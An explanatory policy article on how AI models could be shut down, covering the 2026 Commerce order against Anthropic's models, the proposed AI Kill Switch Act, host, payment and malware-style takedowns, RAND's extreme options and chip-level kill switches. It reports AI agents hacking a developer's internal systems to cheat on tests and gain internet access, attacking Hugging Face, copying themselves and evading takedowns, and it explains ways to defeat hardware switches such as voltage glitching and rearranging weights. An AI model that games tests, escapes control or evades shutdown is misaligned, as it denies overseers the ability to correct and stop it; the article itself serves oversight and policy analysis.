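The leading developers of closed models do not publish their models' file sizes, but Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Copying a file of that size would take about 21 minutes at ten gigabits a second, which a data centre can easily manage, or about a week at 21 megabits a second, the speed of a modest home connection. OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack on Hugging Face, so a thief who could reach the weights and went unnoticed for as long could have copied them even at the slower speed.

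A developer can make model weights harder to take by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents tried to take any weights. But they did hack into some of OpenAI's internal systems to cheat on tests and get more internet access, so a developer can't assume that an agent will stay out of the rest of the developer's network.

Anyone who stole a closed model would still need a server powerful enough to run it. That might stop a lone criminal, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence agency or a large criminal group.

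A closed model also runs on many machines even when nobody has stolen a copy, and Axios notes that this leaves "no single plug to pull" for the most capable systems. This is less of an obstacle to cutting off ordinary customers, because their requests all pass through accounts and services that the developer manages. The developer can refuse those requests however many data centres run the model. Anthropic showed in June that it could cut off customers all over the world in one evening.

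Agents that a company runs for itself have no customer account to close. To stop the July agents, OpenAI would have had to identify the programs running them or halt all inference in its research systems, which would have interrupted much other work. An agent with permission to start programs could make itself harder to stop by starting copies of itself under other names. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments at that time, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security measures.

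### What the Commerce Department did in June

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations and Fable, which has more safeguards, to the public.

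An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could get around the safeguards on the models, and that the administration worried about the models' hacking abilities. The official expected the models to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government strengthened its own security.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its other models stayed available.

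The Commerce Department restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no other way to comply. A press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes this as the department using an export law to shut down the systems. That is not quite accurate, because nothing in the known terms required Anthropic to stop running the models on its own machines or prevented its American staff from using them.

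The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

The government sent one letter to one company, Anthropic, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a closed model. But this was a fairly easy test of the government's power, because Anthropic was willing to obey and the models did nothing to resist.

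### Whether Commerce had the authority

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. The department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national everywhere.

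According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

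An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A developer determined to keep a model running could have made the same argument and asked the court to suspend the order until it ruled. An uncertain legal power may be enough to make a company comply if it wants good relations with the government, but relying on that power in an emergency would be risky.

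### Reluctance to use the switch

The administration sent the letter only after it had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the release. Anthropic disputed that there was an emergency. It argued that the technique for bypassing the safeguards was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic added that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases by the leading developers.

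Whether or not Anthropic was right in this case, a government will probably face a similar argument whenever it tries to withdraw a model early. Evidence of a dangerous tendency is weak until the model has done some damage, and the developer, which knows the most about the model, also has the most to lose from its withdrawal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and that the risk of the government turning off its models could have hindered the sale.

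Customers who depend on a model add to the pressure to keep it running. The organisations that got Mythos back on 26 June included ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They wanted it to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did, and the danger it could have averted grew the longer they went without it. Once businesses have built a model into hospitals or power networks, shutting it down could itself cause harm. This is a reason for developers to keep an older model ready as a replacement, which is easier if they plan for it.

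A government can also have political reasons to shut down a model. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, and notes that no other company received such an order. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but a government that can stop a dangerous model with an unpublished letter could use the same method to punish a company that displeases it. Advocates of decentralization fear this kind of power, and Anthropic asked for a transparent process set out in law.

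### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would create such a process. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. The companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

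The department would also have to consider milder measures for less serious risks. It could require companies to be able to slow a model, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to an earlier version or a backup system. These measures would help when customers can't manage without the model.

The department could order a company to act only after it determined that one of these things had happened:

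- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

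The last trigger is very broad because it requires no damage. An agent that cheated at its work to get a better score might qualify. The bill limits the department's power somewhat by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident. The department would also have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

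Violating the act could bring a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, such as by disobeying an order. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more than $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the model down. But the department could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that defied a court would risk much more.

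### Gaps in the bill

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both of the summer's incidents. As drafted, it might not have applied to either.

The triggers exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A government lawyer could reply that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming would support this reply because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

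In June, the government worried that people might get around the models' safeguards. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and the models had not resisted a shutdown. A demonstration that misuse is possible does not clearly meet any of the triggers, so the department would have to wait for an incident, even though withdrawing Fable was meant to prevent one.

Another weakness is the reporting deadline, which would give a company 15 days after becoming aware of an incident. Only 13 days passed between the start of the main attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's public admission. When agents can copy themselves in an hour, a report two weeks later would mostly help investigators work out what went wrong.

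The bill applies only to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this exempts a new model, which earned nothing in the year before its release. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June. The department could avoid this by treating a series of models as one system. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

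In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. If that fails, someone will have to introduce it again. It may then have a better chance, because Lieu has won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will control the chamber.

### Why an order cannot reach a downloaded copy

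The revenue test applies to companies that make a system available to others through a hosted service or something similar. Someone who downloads a model and runs an agent on their own server does not offer such a service, so the bill does not cover them. The bill also exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

If a rogue agent were running on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the developer, Moonshot AI, could not obey an order to shut it down, because it would have no connection to the machine. Moonshot could close its own paid service, but that would cut off its customers and leave the agent running.

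The bill could cover a large cloud company that sells access to an open-weight model, since the revenue test does not require the company to have developed the model. But hosts divide the revenue from such a model. If fifteen companies each earned $400 million from selling access to K3.1 Pro, the bill would cover none of them, even though they would earn $6 billion in total.

| Where the model runs | Would the bill apply? | What an order could stop |
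|---|---|---|
| A closed model on a large developer's service | Yes, if it passes the revenue and training-cost tests | All the copies that developer runs |
| An unreleased model inside a company | Probably not | Probably nothing |
| An open-weight model on a large commercial host | Yes, if it passes the same tests | That host's copies |
| An open-weight model on a smaller host | No | Nothing |
| A downloaded copy on its operator's own server | No | Nothing |

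Congress could bring more hosts under the bill by lowering the $500 million threshold. This would do little to stop a private copy, because an order works only if it goes to someone who can stop the copy and will obey. If the authorities don't know who runs the copy, they have nobody to send the order to.

The bill would also require a company that both sells access to a model and publishes the weights to maintain the ability to "shut down such technology". It is unclear whether this means only the copies on the company's own service, which it can easily shut down, or every copy in the world, which it can't once the weights are published. The broader reading would in effect prohibit large American companies from releasing weights. The drafters may not have intended this, and nothing in the bill explicitly bans open release.

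### California's earlier shutdown clause

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (Senate Bill 1047, 2024) would have required developers to have the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" before they started training a very large model. The requirement would initially have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train.

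A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies, some fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software. A copy on a stranger's server was therefore a derivative, but the developer had no duty to be able to shut it down.

SB 1047 tried to deal with such copies before they existed. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer also had to test whether people could make the model dangerous by modifying it. The restriction on release would have mattered much more to open-weight developers than the shutdown clause, which they could easily comply with.

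The Californian bill was stronger than H.R. 9917 in one respect, because its duties began before training and did not depend on revenue or on offering the model to customers. They would therefore have covered a large unreleased model like the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would also have required developers to protect weights against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and to tell the state's attorney general if weights they controlled were stolen or escaped in a way that increased the risk of a critical harm.

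Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California needed safeguards against AI catastrophes but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the narrower bill that followed. In July 2025 the committee proposed requiring large developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but not requiring them to have that ability.

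## Stopping released copies through hosts, payments and networks

When a developer cannot stop a copy, the companies that supply its machine, network connection and money may still be able to. Police can order these companies to act, or can seize the equipment themselves.

### Closing accounts and checking customers

A cloud company can close an account within minutes, which stops every copy running in it. Finding the right account may take much longer. Many customers run the same few open-weight models, so a rogue copy of GLM-5.3 may look like any other until a victim complains. After the company closes the account, the agent can open a new one under another name or with another company.

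Identity checks would make this harder. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could help foreigners train large AI models. The rule would also bind foreign companies that resell American cloud services, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). It was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers such checks feasible, partly because cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses.

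Most of these proposals are about training, though. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would check only customers who use more than a set amount of computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) acknowledges that its scheme would miss models that need less computing, including some that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. It argues a threshold low enough to catch every model would produce too much information to be useful.

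An agent running on one eight-chip server would fall far below any threshold meant for training frontier models. Governments could require checks on anyone who rents even one such server, but this would also cover many universities and start-ups. An agent could still use a stolen identity or a host that doesn't check. If something went wrong, police could at least use the records to find out who had rented the machine.

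### Removing weights from websites

Even if a website deletes a model quickly, people may already have copied it. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

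Some people keep spare copies of released models. One Hugging Face account, called "backups", holds other developers' models, including a 685-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. In the account's description, its owner asks the site not to delete it and points out that the duplicates shouldn't take up extra storage. If the site can recognise duplicate data to avoid storing it twice, it can probably also find and remove exact copies of a banned model. Modified versions would be harder to recognise, and the site can't remove copies from private drives.

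Removing a model from download sites mainly affects people who don't yet have a copy, and agents that would otherwise download their weights again after losing a machine. If the main sites all refused to host the model, such an agent would have to keep its own spare copy of a very large file.

### Freezing money

Freezing an agent's funds stops it only when its prepaid server rental runs out, and has no effect on an agent that steals its computing power. Authorities can sometimes freeze cryptocurrency as well as bank accounts. In a June 2026 police operation, investigators restricted the use of more than €41 million in criminal cryptocurrency by flagging it, according to Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026). Flagging presumably works only if exchanges and other businesses refuse the money, so an agent could still spend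 it with anyone who didn't check.

People who lose one way of taking payments also look for another. In 2017 PayPal closed the accounts of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood other sites with traffic to knock them offline. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), the sellers' revenue fell significantly and they switched to cryptocurrency.

### How malware recovers from takedowns

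Police have long taken down malicious software, and their record gives a rough idea of how they might fare against rogue agents. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 web addresses belonging to three malware kits. One of the kits, Gootloader, had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. Police had already taken down servers belonging to another, StealC, in June, and five months later they took down 102 more.

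The best measurements of what happens after a seizure come from services that sell denial-of-service attacks. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of these services, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues found that 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11 services, including nine they had targeted before, and all 11 returned. The owners set up new sites faster than they had the first time, and fewer of them used American companies to register their addresses.

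The takedowns had some effect. The services that came back had 80–90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business. The first round of seizures cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the drop lasted six weeks at most, and the second round made little difference. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research on networks of hijacked computers, which also found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. Operations in which police seized equipment worked best over the long term.

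Lumma, a program that steals passwords, recovered even though its owners lost about 2,300 web addresses in May 2025. Its developer wrote that the main server was in a country the police could not reach, so the police broke in remotely and twice erased its disks, including the backups. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of accounts under attack was back to its usual level by July. Lumma's owners also began to rely less on the American company Cloudflare and more on hosts in Russia. Police dismantled DanaBot in May 2025 too, but it was back by November, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). Its new control servers used Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

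All these programs had people to rebuild them, whereas a rogue agent would have to rebuild itself. Nobody has shown that an agent can recover from a determined police operation.

### A worm with nobody in charge

PlugX, a spying program used by hackers working for the Chinese government, may be a better comparison. In 2020 the hackers released a version that spreads through USB drives. It infected so many computers that the hackers probably could not manage them all, and they abandoned its control server. The French security company Sekoia took over the server's address and watched infected machines try to connect.

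Over six months, connections came from about 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries, according to SecurityWeek. The number of infected computers may have been higher or lower, because computers can share an address or change theirs. The worm was still infecting about 20,000 computers a day, years after its release and with nobody controlling it.

Sekoia found that the PlugX malware had a built-in command to delete itself. Because deleting software from other people's computers raises legal questions, the company did not send the command to every infected computer and left the decision to each country's authorities. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete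 Malware*. The command could not reach offline computers or unplugged USB drives.

Sekoia and the police were also lucky that every infected machine contacted one address and obeyed a command to delete itself. Copies of an AI agent would not necessarily do either.

### How an agent differs from a small program

An agent built on a large model is easier to stop than PlugX in some ways. PlugX could run on almost any Windows computer, and most owners never noticed. Far fewer machines can run GLM-5.3, and anyone who owns or rents out one has good reason to wonder what it is doing. A lost server is also much harder to replace than a lost web address, which a criminal can replace cheaply within hours.

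An agent that sells services would also lose business if it had to keep changing its name. The denial-of-service sellers lost most of their visitors even when their new addresses closely resembled the old ones, and an agent's customers might not follow it either. This would matter less to an agent that got its money by stealing.

In other ways the agent is harder to stop than Lumma. Antivirus companies can identify Lumma's files and delete them wherever they appear. They can't do that with the weights of a popular open model, because most copies belong to people who use them lawfully. Investigators would have to judge each copy by its behaviour, or by the instructions and memory stored with it.

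Police also disrupt malware by arresting the people who run it and seizing the servers that send it orders, but a self-sovereign agent may have no operator and no such servers. Ordinary malware keeps doing what its authors programmed until they change it, whereas an agent might read about a takedown and move to another host the same day.

### RAND's study of extreme measures

If ordinary measures failed against a much more dangerous AI, a government might consider desperate ones. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the American research organisation RAND studied three that the United States could conceivably use alone, at short notice and worldwide. Vermeer assumes that the AI is spreading across the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

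The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how much damage the pulses would do to computers. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken a pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

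The pulses could do more harm to people than to the AI. They might destroy power grids, along with the computers and communications people would need to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

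- **Routing:** The large networks that carry most traffic could stop announcing routes to one another. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably abroad.
- **Domain names:** The 12 organisations that run the root of the domain name system could switch it off, and nine of them are American. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead.
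- **Physical connections:** Governments could disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points in all, besides satellites and private links.

Any of these would badly disrupt finance, public safety and other services that depend on the internet. They would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise this without the internet.

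The remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Systems that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue copies and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever chips it could find. But it might need to be almost as independent as its target to succeed, and people could then lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still highly speculative.

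He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but suggests they would be better whenever the authorities know where the AI is. For current kinds of agents, finding the copies therefore seems more useful to work on than any of the extreme measures.

### What officials could not do in RAND's exercises

RAND has also tested how American officials might respond. In 2025 it ran the same two-hour exercise, Robot Insurgency, with four groups totalling 50 people (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). About a third were current or former government officials and the rest were mostly analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers in a scenario where a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had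 spread around the world.

At first the participants could not tell who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for war if the attacker was China, but if it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the agent spread further. They could not do both, so misidentifying the attacker could have ruined the response.

The groups also had no good way to shut down only the infected machines. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that made and ran those systems, or how to attack the agents. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, but could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

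Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then, partly because the scenario had already let the agents spread everywhere. The exercises are therefore not evidence that real agents could spread this way, but they are better evidence that the government had not prepared. Participants wanted a response plan, backup systems for essential services, and a private channel to China, all of which a government could set up before a crisis.

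### Fewer copies or none

Ordinary takedowns are much better at reducing the number of rogue copies than at eliminating them. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one copy can do. If each copy commits a little fraud, removing 90% of them prevents about 90% of the losses, and society can probably tolerate the rest, as it does spam.

The calculation is different if one copy could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each copy has an independent chance *h* of causing one on any given day. If *N* copies run for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

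P = 1 − (1 − h)^(365 × N)

| Copies running all year | If *h* is 1 in a million | If *h* is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.6% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 31% |

These values of *h* are only illustrations. Cutting the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 removes most of the risk if *h* is 1 in a million, but almost none of it if *h* is 1 in 1,000. At that higher value, even one surviving copy is too dangerous.

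Police and hosts can shut down a rogue agent without finding every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. But somebody may have the weights and the agent's instructions on a drive, and could start it again years later. Police and hosts would have to be ready to repeat the work for as long as anyone kept those files.

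## Kill switches built into AI chips

Hosts and police have to find each rogue copy before they can stop it, but every copy of a large model needs AI chips, which are much harder to make than copies of a file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI through its hardware, reports that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making the most advanced processors in 2023. If every new chip contained a kill switch, an authority might be able to stop a model that no company controls, even on a machine whose owner refuses to help.

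### Stop signals and expiring licences

The simplest design is an external stop signal, a signed message from an authority that halts the chip when it arrives. This is fast, and the chips keep running if the authority's own computers fail. But whoever controls the server that houses the chip, which could be a rogue agent, can filter out the message or disconnect the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes an expiring licence as the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

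With an expiring licence, the chip stops unless it receives permission to continue:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and sends the result back as a licence.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then adds to its allowance of computing.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. If it reaches zero before the next licence arrives, the chip stops.

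The random number changes each time, so nobody can reuse an old licence. An agent that blocked the messages would only stop itself from getting new licences.

This design is slower than a stop signal. If licences last 30 days, a chip that has just renewed can run for 30 days after the authority decides to stop it, while Palisade's agents set up copies in an hour or less. Hourly licences would work faster, but then a brief outage at the authority could stop every chip. If the licence instead limits the amount of computation, an agent could make a week's allowance last ten weeks by running the chip at a tenth of its speed. A clock inside the hardware would prevent this, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock as a requirement.

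Ansari describes a RAND scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip whose licence runs out slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. An agent that usually produced 50 tokens a second would produce one every two seconds, about as slow as the model Anthropic ran on TV boxes.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat more than one switch. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and checks its own licences. When a block's allowance runs out, the block introduces errors that make the chip useless.

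Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be bigger. An attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to corrupt the licence check or the counter by briefly changing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have learned that defending against such attacks takes extra circuitry.

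Ansari points out that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not economically open and alter thousands of chips one by one. That difficulty would help limit the training of large models, which takes thousands of chips, but it would do less to stop someone from running a rogue copy of GLM-5.3, which would require altering only eight. An agent can't open a server by itself, so the switch would work better against an agent that escaped than against one with a rich and determined human helper.

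One security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) was pessimistic about tamper-resistant hardware in general. The expert said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device built to guard secret keys) they had got hold of.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from within roughly 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key and using it in another device.

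The location check is precise enough to tell which country a chip is in. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. To turn the check into a kill switch, a manufacturer could make chips that run normally only if a landmark confirms their location. The people who controlled the landmarks could then disable a chip by not responding to it. Petrie and colleagues would limit this power by hiding each chip's identity from the landmarks and letting chips use landmarks belonging to several states.

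Location checks would catch smuggled chips, but a rogue agent would probably run on chips that were exactly where they were supposed to be.

### A processor that enforces agreed rules

Petrie and colleagues combine these ideas in a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. The AI chip and its memory would sit inside a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record what the AI chip did and block computations that broke a set of rules.

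The rules might require a licence for any use of the chip, restrict its location or forbid training runs above a certain size. The chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of states could set them by jointly signing each change. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless its owner installed an update about every three months.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase its secret keys and could also burn out microscopic fuses, ruining the AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests coating the chip with a thin layer of particles that an electric charge would ignite. It also warns that an attacker might exploit the chip's connections to other parts of the machine without tampering with the chip itself.

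Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari notes that nobody has established how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

### What exists and what is on paper

Many of the basic parts of a kill switch are already on sale, mostly because cloud companies wanted to protect each customer's data from other customers, but nobody designed them to resist the chip's owner.

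| Mechanism | State in April 2026, according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| Starting only with firmware signed by the manufacturer | On sale in Nvidia's H100, without protection against physical attack |
| Counting a chip's operations | Counters on sale in the H100, but designed for finding faults |
| Unlocking chip features with a paid licence | On sale as Intel On Demand |
| Checking location by timing signals | Possible soon with software |
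| Expiring licences that resist a determined owner | Needs research |
| Embedded off-switches | Detailed circuit design, but still needs research |
| FlexHEG | Early design |
| Permission that several governments must sign | Concept only |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, and that the technology would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in December 2026, the metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034.

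### Stopping every chip, one building or one model

An authority can stop every chip that carries the switch by issuing no more licences. It doesn't have to know where the rogue copies are, but the shutdown also stops every lawful use of those chips.

Stopping the chips in one building requires a separate licence for each chip and a reliable register of where the chips are. Stopping them would be useful if investigators had traced a copy of an agent to a data centre whose owner or government would not cooperate, but it would not help investigators find the copy.

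Stopping one model wherever it runs would come closest to what the developer of a closed model can do. To do this, the chip would have to identify the model, and researchers don't know how to make that work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the related question of how to ensure that particular code and weights run only with a licence that the chip verifies.

One could calculate a fingerprint, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with a list of forbidden fingerprints. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Someone can also rearrange the weights without affecting the model at all. A simplified layer of a neural network turns an input *x* into an output *y* like this:

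y = B × f(A × x)

Here A and B are tables of weights, and *f* is a simple function that applies to each intermediate value separately. If someone swaps two rows of A and the matching two columns of B, *y* stays exactly the same. A layer with 1,000 intermediate values can be arranged in 1,000! equivalent ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits, so no list of fingerprints could cover them.

A better check could ignore the order of the weights and measure how similar they are to the forbidden model's. That might catch a lightly fine-tuned copy. Heavier fine-tuning, merging and compression would make the comparison less certain, and a new model trained to imitate the old one's answers would not have to share any of its weights. Each chip in an eight-chip server also holds only part of the model. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar problem with systems built from several models, where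 a chip running one model has no easy way to detect the others.

Even a perfect check might not help, because the instructions and memory that distinguish a rogue copy of GLM-5.3 from a lawful one reach the chip as ordinary data. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that FlexHEG chips can't determine whether someone using them to look for software flaws wants to repair those flaws or exploit them. An order to block GLM-5.3 would therefore also stop every lawful user whose chip obeyed it.

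Permitting approved models is much easier than blocking forbidden ones. An authority can sign an approved file, and any change to the file invalidates the signature. Petrie and colleagues suggest signing popular models as safe, so that people could always run them without a licence. But if chips ran only signed models, everyone who fine-tuned a model would need permission to use the result, which would remove much of the reason to publish weights.

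Petrie and colleagues also propose "controlled deployment", in which a developer encrypts a model so that only approved chips can decrypt it. Other people could then run the model on their own premises but not copy or change it. This could be a useful compromise for future models, but it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### The chips already in use

Building kill switches into new AI chips would not add them to old ones. If one million chips lack the switch and each copy of an agent needs eight chips, they could run 125,000 copies. The real number of chips without a switch is higher, since Nvidia alone has sold millions of AI chips for data centres.

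Old chips gradually break or go to scrap. The table below assumes that a fifth of those remaining do so each year.

| Years from now | Chips without the switch | Copies needing eight chips | Copies needing one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 328,000 | 41,000 | 328,000 |
| 10 | 107,000 | 13,400 | 107,000 |
| 20 | 11,500 | 1,400 | 11,500 |

These are upper limits, because most owners would be using the chips for something else and a rogue agent would have to rent or hijack them. After ten years the old chips would probably be too slow to compete with new ones, but an agent whose only goal is to survive doesn't need the fastest hardware. People who disliked the switch might also pay more for chips without it, which would give owners a reason to keep the old ones running.

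Manufacturers might be able to add a switch to some existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie proposed this in earlier work as the fastest way to introduce a hardware-backed switch, though his embedded design would be much more secure. Owners would have to install the update, and those with something to hide presumably wouldn't install it. Governments could also buy up old chips or move them into monitored data centres, as Barnett proposes.

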